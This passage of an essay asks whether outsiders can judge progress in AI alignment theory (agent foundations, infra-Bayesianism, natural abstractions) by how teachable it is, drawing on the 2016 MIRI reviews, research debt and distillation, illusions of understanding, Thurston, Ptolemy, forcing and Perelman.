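# Distillation, explainers and teachability as public tests of progress in alignment theory

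## Three hard theories and the problem of judging them from outside

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing systems. Alignment theory, or agent foundations, is the mathematical and conceptual part, which studies what an idealized intelligent agent is and how to make its goals safe. The *Theory* chapter of the 2025 shallow review, a survey of technical AI safety, lists agency, optimization strength, decision theory, abstractions and concepts among the things the field tries to define. The field is small and its main texts are difficult, so only a few people can tell whether one of its theories has advanced. Since about 2020, others have tried to increase that number with explanatory texts, exercises, prizes and paid teaching work.

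### Why no experiment settles the matter

In most of machine learning, researchers can test a claimed improvement on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, and anyone can compare the results. Alignment theory has no equivalent, and *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) gives a practitioner's account of why. Scientists look for the laws behind what they observe, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms and need not ask whether the axioms describe anything. Altair's work falls between the two because it studies agents, which belong to the real world, using almost wholly mathematical methods. The powerful agents it concerns do not exist yet, and building one to study it would create the danger that the theorists hope to avert. Existing AI models, in Altair's view, do not display the phenomenon. Altair compares the work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out a theory of computation in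 1936 and probably did not need an experiment to overcome any of the difficulties.

A commenter under Altair's essay wrote a hostile reply longer than the essay. The commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that doesn't address humans or current AI models, when both are somewhat agentic and anyone can query the models cheaply. The commenter also regards Turing as a selected example, since most mathematics never finds a practical use and people remember the part that did. Someone else answered that information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity came from this sort of thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. Both points about selection seem fair, but neither helps an outsider tell whether a particular current theory will turn out to be useful.

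Proofs can be checked, and computers have become good at checking them. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu reports that the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI has sped up the first two enormously, but digestion, when people come to understand the proof, remains "subjective and human-paced" in Tao's words. In alignment theory the trouble starts earlier, with the definitions. A theorem about an idealized agent can be correct but useless because the definition of the agent leaves out what matters about real ones, and a proof checker cannot detect that omission.

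### Embedded agency, infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, pressing buttons and seeing pixels. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same stuff. She has no clean channels of input and output, is smaller than the world she has to model, and can reason about herself and alter herself. A good theory exists for Alexei. It is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a formula for an agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, though no computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant want to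 understand Emmy equally well, and they sort what is missing under four headings: how she chooses (decision theory), how she models a world too big for her (embedded world-models), how she can build a smarter successor that respects her goals (robust delegation), and how she keeps her own parts from working against her (subsystem alignment). The prose is friendly and has cartoons, but it is hard to know what would count as a solution. In a 2026 discussion under the post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter described the area as full of ill-defined problems and gave the example of counterlogicals, claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Such objects do not exist, so somebody has to do philosophy before anyone can list the properties that a theory of them should have. A working mathematician in the same thread had the same impression.

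Infra-Bayesianism starts from the fact that Emmy is smaller than the world. A Bayesian reasoner has a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the world might work, and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. Many of the standard guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. This assumption fails for an agent inside the world, because the world contains the agent itself and possibly other agents more complex still. The failure is called non-realizability. In their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, asked what guarantees such an agent can still have. They let a hypothesis describe only part of the world ("every other bit is a 0") and leave the rest open. In the simplest case, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. They took this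 idea from imprecise probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that it has a long history. The agent picks the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows, and the mathematics then gives a lower bound on its expected reward.

The *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, gives the definition in a few lines that are easy to repeat, but the theory is harder to use. Diffractor and Vanessa warned their readers of "a tower of novel concepts that build on each other", with too much to absorb in one sitting, and Adam Shimi (2021), who wrote an early explainer, called the posts really dense. Diffractor and Vanessa now send beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* because their own sequence uses obsolete notation. One reader picked the sequence as a favourite among the agent foundations work of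 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it." The praise may be sincere, and the reader did take a useful metaphor from the posts, but an outsider can learn very little from it about whether the theorems matter.

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions concerns whether different minds, human or artificial, form the same concepts. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the idea that most details of a system make no difference far away from it, and that a short summary can capture those that do. (A driver needs the position and speed of the lorry ahead and can ignore its molecules.) Wentworth's hypothesis is that most physical systems allow summaries of this kind, that human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones. If so, alignment becomes a good deal simpler,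 since an AI system would already have something close to the concepts people use to state their wishes. Wentworth wants to prove theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions, and eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that identifies the abstractions in an environment and writes them in a standard format. Researchers could then use it to test the hypothesis on the real world, so an experiment might eventually settle the question, but the theory needed to build the thermometer has to come first.

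Wentworth's work is laborious to read for a different reason than infra-Bayesianism is. He developed the ideas across many linked posts, and when Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan summarized them in *Natural Abstractions*, they worked out formal proofs of several results themselves. The shallow review's entry on *Natural abstractions* lists one to ten full-time equivalents working in the area.

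### What happened when a funder asked experts

The obvious solution is to have clever people with the right training read the papers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, did this for MIRI's work on agent foundations, which the grant-maker's staff found "especially difficult to evaluate". They asked MIRI for five of its best recent results; Garrabrant was first author of two of the papers. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. The advisers and the grant staff then met for a day.

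Open Philanthropy's staff came away thinking that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. Reviewers found the work on the whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper on theorem provers. The advisers' discussion left the impression that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years. Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but recommended $500,000. Its staff wrote that they were not confident they fully understood the research.

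MIRI staff had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more back-and-forth than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. The prediction came true. If MIRI was right, the verdict carried little information, but the same prediction could be used to excuse a poor verdict on bad work. In its public response, MIRI (2016) pointed to logical induction, a newer method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Two of the reviewed papers had led directly to it. If the reviewers could not see the importance of those papers, perhaps the exposition was weak, or perhaps the importance was "inherently difficult to assess from the papers alone". MIRI's director, Soares (2016), leaned towards the second explanation. He wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*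 that the choice of problems rests on mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions is very hard to transfer to someone else. He also agreed with one reviewer that the significance of a paper is largely a subjective question.

The next year Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its staff gave two main reasons. They had made other grants in the area by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement, and a machine learning researcher of outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. They had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work, and on balance their advisers' opinions still left them sceptical. One reviewer therefore had a large influence on the decision. That reviewer may well have been right, but a method of assessment that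 depends so heavily on finding such a person is fragile, and donors without the same contacts cannot repeat it.

### Research debt and distillation

Weak exposition is a complaint in every technical field. In *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online machine learning journal Distill, Chris Olah and Shan Carter use the title term for the explanatory work that a field has left undone, which each new reader then has to do alone. They compare it to technical debt, which programmers build up when they write code quickly and put off tidying it. Their list of the forms it takes, as reproduced on the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, has four entries: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and noise, meaning more papers than anyone can filter. The example given for bad notation is the convention that an object with extra electrons counts as negative.

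They propose distillation as the remedy. This means reworking a hard piece of research so that others can understand it, often by changing its concepts or notation. The resulting text, video or set of exercises is called an explainer.

Their case for it rests on a small cost model. Let *a* be the effort that goes into explaining an idea, *b* the effort that each reader needs to understand it, and *N* the number of readers. The total cost is then

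*a* + *bN*.

An author writes up a theory once, but every reader has to do the work of understanding it. Suppose, for illustration, that an author spends 20 hours writing up a theory and each reader then needs 40 hours to understand it. With 50 readers, the total is 20 + 50 × 40 = 2,020 hours. If somebody spends another 300 hours on a distillation that cuts the reading time to 10 hours, the total falls to 320 + 50 × 10 = 820 hours, a saving of 1,200. Even tiny savings add up on a popular blog. Olah and Carter estimate that saving one second for each of 100,000 readers saves about 30 hours.

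When a theory has few readers, distilling it can take more time than it saves. The distillation in the example took 300 hours and saves each reader 30, so it breaks even at ten readers, which is roughly the upper estimate for the number of people working on natural abstractions. For theories of this size, the saving to existing researchers hardly justifies the work, so to be worthwhile an explainer has to bring in people who would otherwise have stayed away. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, notes that each Distill article required a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer, and that the journal stopped in 2021, largely because of burnout. The model measures only hours and assumes that the understanding is worth having, so a clear account of an empty theory also lowers *b*.

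Two other claims in the essay matter more for judging theories than the arithmetic does. One is that explaining an idea well often means transforming it. Olah and Carter write that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot hand the job to less skilled people. If they are right, a successful explainer may contain research of its own, and some of the credit for what readers learn belongs to the distiller rather than to the original theory.

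The other claim is that people who cannot explain an idea well often do not understand it as well as they could. This allows for exceptions, and it concerns the explainer's understanding, which may be poor even when the idea is excellent. Olah and Carter also remark that some researchers hold a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have made public. They support all this with experience, not data, though anyone who has tried to teach a subject they half knew will probably find it plausible. The claim bears directly on the choice MIRI offered its critics in 2016. An opaque paper might come from researchers who understand their idea but write badly, or from researchers who do not yet understand it, and the paper looks much the same in both cases.

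Trying to teach the theory to a newcomer might tell these cases apart. The newcomer should have the general background but no part in making the theory and no private access to the people who developed it. Dewey would not qualify, because he had so many conversations with MIRI's staff. For the test to be public, people outside the theory's inner circle must also be able to observe and judge the outcome. A newcomer's solved exercise can meet that standard, but an adviser's impression of an unpublished result, which is what Open Philanthropy had to rely on for logical induction in 2016, cannot. Wentworth himself later called for distillers, and existing explainers and courses offer a good deal to observe, from newcomers who can restate an idea to newcomers who prove something with it. If outsiders cannot check a theory directly, can they check whether it can be taught, and would that tell them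 whether it has made progress?

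## The argument from teachability to progress

Anyone who judges a theory by whether outsiders can learn it is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. A theory that newcomers can learn has content that does not depend on its authors.
2. Newcomers who extend the theory show that this content does work.
3. Content of this kind counts as progress on the original problem.

If all three premises are true, a donor who cannot follow infra-Bayesianism could still draw a conclusion about the theory by watching how capable people fare when they study it. How plausible the premises are depends a good deal on what "learn" means. Someone who can paraphrase a theory has in some sense learned it, and so has someone who can prove new theorems with it.

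### Four levels of learning

The weakest sign of learning is restatement, when a newcomer can say the idea in other words. It shows only that the text is clear enough for an outsider to tell what it is about. The geometer William Thurston's 1993 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* gives an example from his early papers on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. The papers included remarks such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", which remained mysterious to most mathematicians who read them. A reader can rephrase that remark (the invariant tells you how much the layers twist, like a corkscrew) and still be unable to calculate the invariant for a single example.

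Working use means that the newcomer can solve exercises or compute examples. If several people who have never met each other or the authors all get the same answer to a new exercise, the definitions settle the answer without help from the authors. This is good support for premise 1, unlike restatement alone. Correct answers can still hide a poor grasp, though. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but his verbal explanation missed the real reason and would have produced wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. A good set of exercises therefore includes variants that the text never worked through. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) gives the general principle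 that understanding is an ability, which people demonstrate by correctly inferring what would happen if things were different.

A newcomer who finds a real error or gap in the original cannot simply be deferring to its authors, because a student who did that would repeat their mistakes. The correction counts against one particular result, but it also shows an outsider that the theory has standards of right and wrong that bind its authors too. If a theory were sufficiently vague, no outsider could show that anything in it was wrong. The absence of corrections means much less, because a careful author may leave few errors to find.

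The strongest sign of progress is a newcomer using the theory to prove or build something new. Outsiders can conclude that the theory contains more than its authors put into it once they have checked that the new result is not trivial and that the authors did not supply the idea for it.

### Why a reader's own report is not enough

A reader who finishes an explainer and reports that everything is now clear has not reached even the lowest of these levels, because they have not yet restated anything. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments suggesting that such reports are very weak evidence of understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings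 of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again. In studies of this design, according to Ylikoski, the ratings dropped strongly at each re-rating, and participants were often shocked at their own ignorance.

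Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor report an effect size of 0.49, calculated from two of the original studies, meaning the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that ratings fell for explanations but little or not at all for facts, procedures and narratives. People can tell whether they know a country's capital, the recipe for a dish or the plot of a film, but they misjudge whether they know how a zipper works. A theory of agents also explains how something works, so we should expect readers to misjudge how well they understand it.

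The result has other possible explanations. Wilson mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when measured again. That may account for part of the drop, although it is hard to see why it would not also affect ratings for capitals and film plots. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest that the first ratings may concern what a device does, not how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives a similar account. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, and people may answer that easier question when they rate themselves. If so, Rozenblit and Keil's participants were less deluded than they seem. The confusion is just as serious a problem for judging explainers, though, because a reader who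 has learned what infra-Bayesianism is for can easily report understanding how it works.

In Wilson's own experiments, participants who wrote explanations of some devices lowered their ratings even more for devices they had not explained than for those they had. Explaining seems to reduce people's confidence generally as well as expose particular gaps. The lower rating therefore doesn't measure their understanding either, and an outsider can learn more from the written explanation and the answer to the test question.

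Training does not seem to cure the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, though not everyday ones. This is a problem for a teaching test, which would recruit newcomers with the right background. Explainers may strengthen the illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites research suggesting that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them. Ylikoski suspects that researchers are worse off than Keil's participants, who could at least compare their answer with an expert's, because an open question has no correct expert explanation to read. This hypothesis fits a theory whose only experts are its authors, though Ylikoski has no measurements of scientists to support it.

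Shiffrin, Keil and colleagues list two illusions that can occur together in any act of teaching. The teacher believes that the learner has understood what was meant, and the learner believes that the teacher understands the subject well and is right about it. Both can be satisfied even though the teacher has conveyed very little. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends formal modelling and preregistration (publishing a study's plan before running it) as ways to expose such illusions. A distiller could adapt preregistration by announcing in advance which problems a reader of the explainer should be able to solve.

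### Thurston's two subjects

The best support for premise 2 comes from Thurston, who worked on two subjects and saw them develop in opposite ways. His essay answered the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn, who had proposed treating speculation and proof as separate roles in mathematics. Thurston objected to the assumption that progress consists of proving theorems. He thought mathematicians produce human understanding, and succeed when other people can think about mathematics more clearly and effectively. He pointed to the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a massive computer calculation. He thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof, and arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was. He went further in a 2010 online post, quoted in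 *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), writing that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding".

Thurston first worked on foliations. He quickly proved dramatic theorems and wrote them up in what he calls a conventional, formidable style, which assumed a lot of background that had not been standardized. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised each other not to go into it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought that good questions remained, but that his proofs were too hard to learn and he had misjudged what his colleagues wanted, which was to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

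He took a different approach to his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds (spaces that look like ordinary space from close up). He had conjectured that all such spaces have a certain geometric structure, and had proved this for a large class of them. He wrote notes that tried to convey how he thought instead of rushing out the proofs, and his mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Readers who worked through the notes in seminars told him that they were inspiring and beautiful, but that the seminar had spent three weeks on one section or another. By 1993 many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and there was room for others to find and publish different proofs of his theorem, which led to interesting new concepts.

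Both episodes are Thurston's own recollections, and he had a stake in the argument. Jaffe and Quinn had used his geometric conjecture as an example of speculative mathematics, so he was defending his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) remarks that people who quote him often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but complained that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" and the goal of having proofs in the written record. They added that his analysis might suit other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have weaker tools for establishing reliability. Alignment theory also has weak tools for checking its definitions, and shared understanding may be the best check available, though a small community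 can share a mistake.

The foliation story supports premise 2 less clearly than the manifold story does. The theorems about foliations were significant, but people stopped extending them. Thurston also observes that mathematicians follow fads, because most of them dislike being lonely and have trouble staying excited about a subject without colleagues who share their interest. How often people extend a theory therefore depends partly on how much credit and company they get from working on it. A single serious extension does show that the theory's content can be used to produce further results, but the number of extensions is a poor measure of how useful that content is.

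### Where the argument is weakest

Suppose somebody proposed chess as a theory of war. Newcomers could learn it from a book, solve problems that aren't in the book, find mistakes in published analyses and discover new openings. They would have reached every level of learning, and premises 1 and 2 would both be true of chess, but a general would still learn almost nothing about war from it. Chess is learnable because its rules are clear and fertile because they have rich consequences, and neither fact depends on whether the rules resemble a battle.

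A mathematical theory of agents could be in the same position. Newcomers might keep proving theorems about the theory's own objects (internal results) without making progress on the question that made people want the theory. Shiffrin and colleagues list this among common illusions in science as "understanding something other than the goal". Their example is the belief that we understand how memories form because we understand the anatomy of the hippocampus, the part of the brain required for this kind of learning. The anatomical knowledge is real, and people can teach it and add to it, but it doesn't explain memory.

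Thurston did not have this problem, because premise 3 is close to true by definition in pure mathematics. He suggested that mathematics might be the smallest subject that includes the natural numbers, geometry and whatever mathematicians study, where mathematicians are the people who advance human understanding of mathematics. As their thinking changes, so does the subject matter. A group that sets out to solve one problem and instead develops a beautiful theory of something else has still done worthwhile mathematics. Alignment theorists do not have that freedom, because they still need an answer to their original question.

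Premise 3 therefore needs additional support that teaching cannot provide. Someone has to show that the theory's objects correspond to the things the problem is about, or that one of its results answers a question people could ask before the theory existed. Newcomers may be good at noticing when this is missing, since they usually arrive because of the original problem and have not yet spent years on the formalism. But they can also become absorbed in the exercises and forget to check.

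### Putting numbers on the test

Even with a weak third premise, teachability can be evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much. All the numbers that follow are invented, and only the way they combine matters. An outsider starts with a 30% probability that a theory is a real advance on its motivating problem. Suppose that capable newcomers manage to restate a theory in 60% of the cases where it is a real advance and in 30% of the cases where it is not. After a successful restatement, the probability of a real advance is

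(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%.

Extension happens less often but better distinguishes real advances from other work. Suppose its probability is 40% for a real advance and 5% otherwise. Starting from 30%, as in every row of the table, the same calculation puts the probability of a real advance at 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.035), or about 77%, if an extension appears. If none appears, the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.665), or about 21%.

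| What happens | Chance if the advance is real | Chance if it is not | Probability of a real advance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers restate the theory | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Newcomers fail to restate it | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| A newcomer extends it | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| No newcomer extends it | 60% | 95% | 21% |

An extension by a newcomer raises the estimate by 47 percentage points, while the lack of one lowers it by only nine, because most theories, including good ones, do not get one.

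The 5% figure is questionable because it depends on an assumption about premise 3. If newcomers extend fertile but irrelevant theories (the chess kind) as often as real advances, and never extend empty ones, then 5% implies that only one in eight theories that aren't real advances is fertile (an eighth of 40% is 5%). If half of them are fertile, the 5% becomes 20%, and an extension raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to 46%, the same increase as from a restatement.

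On the assumptions just given, a second extension would leave the outsider's estimate at 77%, because the first has already shown that the theory isn't empty, and further ones are equally likely whether it is a real advance or a fertile game. Someone who treated the second extension as fresh evidence of the same strength would mistakenly go from 77% to 96%. A long list of follow-up papers can therefore look much more persuasive than it is. To go above 77%, the outsider needs evidence about whether the theory bears on its problem.

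### Objections to the test

Young ideas are normally badly explained. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter call it "extremely natural" for them to pass through a stage of debt, like early prototypes in engineering. If real advances and dead ends are equally unreadable at two years old, an outsider learns nothing from a newcomer's failure to learn one of them. That seems right, and in the calculation it moves the 60% and the 30% closer together, so the estimate hardly changes in either direction. Olah and Carter also complain, however, that researchers tend to stop at the prototype. Once a theory has had several years and competent people have worked hard on explaining it, its youth becomes a less plausible reason for newcomers' failure to learn it.

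Thurston's experience also counts against the argument, because it shows that assimilation can take decades. His geometric conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually proved, went against thirty years of trends in topology, and topologists took a while to understand what it meant and why it was relevant. At a workshop at Bowdoin in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to the topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to prepare the analysts for them, and the reverse was true of other parts. For many more parts, nobody in the audience had the background to follow in under an hour. He got almost no feedback on the papers containing the substance of the proof, and few people worked through the deeper sections of the notes until much later. An outsider who judged the work in 1980 by whether newcomers had mastered its hardest parts would have wrongly concluded that it was not progress.

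But that outsider would have seen people around the world writing for copies of the notes, and seminars spending three weeks on a section and coming back for more. Restatement and working use can appear within a few years even when the deepest material takes far longer, so it makes sense to look for them first. Thurston had already won a major geometry prize in 1976, which probably helped attract readers, and an unknown author with equally good notes might have waited longer. Early citations are a misleading sign. Mathematicians began to quote and use his theorem very quickly because of the available documentation, their trust in him and the opinion of experts he had talked to, so someone counting citations would have mistaken that trust for working use.

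A small field has few learners to test, since people with the right training and several spare months are scarce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is only a one in four chance that any capable newcomer makes a serious attempt. The chance of an extension then falls from 40% to 10% for a real advance and from 5% to 1.25% otherwise. The ratio is still eight, so an extension would raise the estimate to 77%, as before. The absence of one now lowers the estimate only from 30% to 28%, which makes it very weak evidence. The outsider therefore needs to find out how many people tried, how long they spent and where they gave up. Prizes and paid teaching can supply more learners, and what those learners can do afterwards is still evidence, even though they may have come for the money.

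Small fields lack teachers too. Thurston writes that within a subfield, one person can often explain the solution of a major problem to another in minutes, using gestures, pictures and sound effects, while the written paper takes hours or days to read. In a large subject, a newcomer can get this help from people who did not invent the theory, but in a field of ten, the authors may be the only people to ask. Learning from them gives the newcomer the private access that the test was meant to exclude, but avoiding them means giving up the ordinary way of learning mathematics. A fair test of whether the theory can survive without its authors is whether someone they taught can teach a stranger who goes on to solve new problems.

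## Teachable errors and correct results that few could follow

Claudius Ptolemy's astronomy would easily pass that test. His *Almagest*, written in Alexandria in the second century AD, puts a motionless Earth near the centre of the planets' paths. Each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle, the deferent. The combination explains why Mars sometimes seems to stop and go backwards for a couple of months. Centuries after Ptolemy's death, students in Baghdad, Damascus, Paris and Kraków learned the theory from books and used it to calculate where the planets would be.

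Later astronomers also corrected and extended Ptolemy's work. Ptolemy thought that the Sun's farthest point from the Earth stayed fixed in the zodiac, but around 900 al-Battani found it almost 17 degrees from where Ptolemy had put it. Ptolemy's model of the Moon had a worse fault: it made the Moon's distance vary so much that the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, which anyone can see is false. In the fourteenth century Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus built a new model, largely from Ptolemy's own kind of circles, that removed most of this variation.

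So newcomers reached every level of learning with a theory that has the planets going round the wrong body. The geometry shows how this could happen. Let **M** be the position of Mars measured from the Sun, and **E** the position of the Earth measured from the Sun. An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction

**M** − **E**.

The first term traces out Ptolemy's deferent and the second his epicycle, so the epicycle of Mars is the Earth's own orbit drawn in the wrong place. Ptolemy gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 and the deferent a radius of 60. Their ratio is 0.658, close to the modern ratio of 0.656 between the orbital radii of Earth and Mars. His students were therefore learning something true about relative motion, even though he was wrong about what was moving.

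Whether premise 3 (that such content is progress on the original problem) holds for Ptolemy therefore depends on the problem. His theory helped people work out where to look for Mars next month, but it misled them about how the planets are arranged. Teaching it to more students would not have revealed the error, because an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred arrangement can give the same directions in the sky. In 1610 Galileo's telescope showed Venus going through a full set of phases. Ptolemy had placed Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look more than a crescent. The decisive evidence was a new observation, of a kind that alignment theorists cannot yet make. This one case doesn't tell us how often teachable theories are wrong, but it shows that a theory can be taught successfully for fourteen centuries and still be wrong.

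### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

Ptolemy's students could at least calculate something. An explanation can also please its readers without giving them anything to use, and in 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues found a simple way to bring this about. They described psychological phenomena to participants and then offered explanations. The good ones gave a mechanism, while the bad ones merely repeated the finding in other words. Half of each kind also contained a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the explanation. The first study had 81 participants without special training, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. They rated their satisfaction on a scale from −3 to +3, with these averages:

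| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant remark barely changed ratings of the good explanations, but it raised the circular ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. The gap between good and bad shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that a second study found the same pattern among students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course. Those students most resemble the readers of an explainer, since they had learned enough to recognize the vocabulary. In the third study, the remark did not mislead experts.

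The effect may be less reliable than these figures suggest. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate it had largely failed, and in their own experiments people trusted neuroscience when it supported what they already believed. A follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins did replicate it, and according to *Idea Technology and Ideology* the effect was strongest for bad explanations. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer longer explanations, and ones that add an empty label for the thing they explain.

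A theory with a large vocabulary of its own offers many labels that can be mistaken for explanations. Readers can easily restate the claim that a system pursues goals because it is "goal-directed", but the claim is circular. This is one more reason to give restatement little weight, and to ask readers for a prediction or calculation that they could not get from a circular explanation.

### Forcing, which people could use before they could see through it

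Correct results can also be hard to teach. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than counting numbers, although both are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size between these two. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, cannot disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen used a method called forcing to show that they cannot prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict each other.

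The aim is to build a structure that satisfies all the axioms but in which the hypothesis fails. *A beginner's guide to forcing* (Chow, 2007) explains the plan. It starts with a structure *M* that satisfies the axioms and is countable, meaning that someone outside it could list all its members. *M* therefore lacks most subsets of the counting numbers, but it contains a set that serves as its ℵ₂, the second infinite size above that of the counting numbers. Since that set is also countable from outside, we can assign a different subset of the counting numbers to each of its members and record the assignments in a function *F*. If *F* belongs to *M*, then *M* contains at least ℵ₂ such subsets, so ℵ₁ lies between the size of the counting numbers and the number of their subsets, and the hypothesis is false in *M*. If *F* is missing, we add it and everything that can be built from it to get a larger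 structure *M*[*F*]. The hard part is choosing *F* so that the larger structure still satisfies the axioms and the set that served as ℵ₂ does not collapse to a smaller size. Cohen built *F* one step at a time and kept track of which facts about the finished structure each step had already forced to be true.

More than forty years later, Chow wrote that forcing was still "totally mysterious" to the vast majority of mathematicians. He called it an open exposition problem, by analogy with an open research problem. Solving one means explaining a subject so clearly that students feel they could have found the results themselves. Chow did not think he had solved this one. But he observed that readers of the existing textbooks could check the basic theorems and move on fairly quickly to independence proofs of their own.

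People were extending forcing while its origin still looked like magic to them. If a newcomer can use a theory but can't see how anyone could have thought of it, the fault is in the exposition, and an outsider shouldn't count it against the theory. The case for forcing as progress doesn't depend on teaching either. Forcing produced an external result, meaning an answer to a question older than the theory, because Cantor had asked his question decades before Cohen was born.

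Better explanations of forcing came later. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022) describes starting with an advanced reference work that was poorly suited to self-study, then reading Nik Weaver's short *Forcing for Mathematicians* a couple of times, which "made everything clear". Such a report is weak evidence by itself, because people often overestimate how well they understand something, as Rozenblit and Keil's experiments showed. But this reader then wrote an introduction to the subject, closely following Weaver's choice of definitions, and anyone can check whether it is right.

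### Perelman's readers

Between November 2002 and July 2003, Grigori Perelman posted three papers, totaling fewer than 70 pages, that proved Thurston's geometrization conjecture about three-dimensional spaces and, with it, the century-old Poincaré conjecture. He used Ricci flow, a process Richard Hamilton introduced that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through metal, and showed how to control the places where the space pinches. The papers left out a great deal, and although Perelman lectured on them in the United States in 2003, he never wrote a longer version.

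Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote out Perelman's proof for him, each pair producing an account several hundred pages long. Kleiner and Lott posted their notes as they worked. They reported some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, but his own methods were enough to repair them all. For these teams, explaining the proof also meant checking it, because writing out a missing step shows whether it works.

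This is the best case for treating distillation as a test. Separate groups that had not helped make the proof rebuilt it in public and found that it held. But they were specialists with years of relevant training, and it still took them about three years. Anyone who judged the proof in 2003 by whether an ordinary topologist could follow it would have wrongly rejected it. The Mochizuki affair began similarly, with a respected mathematician, a famous problem and papers that hardly anyone could read.

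### Fourteen years with one step

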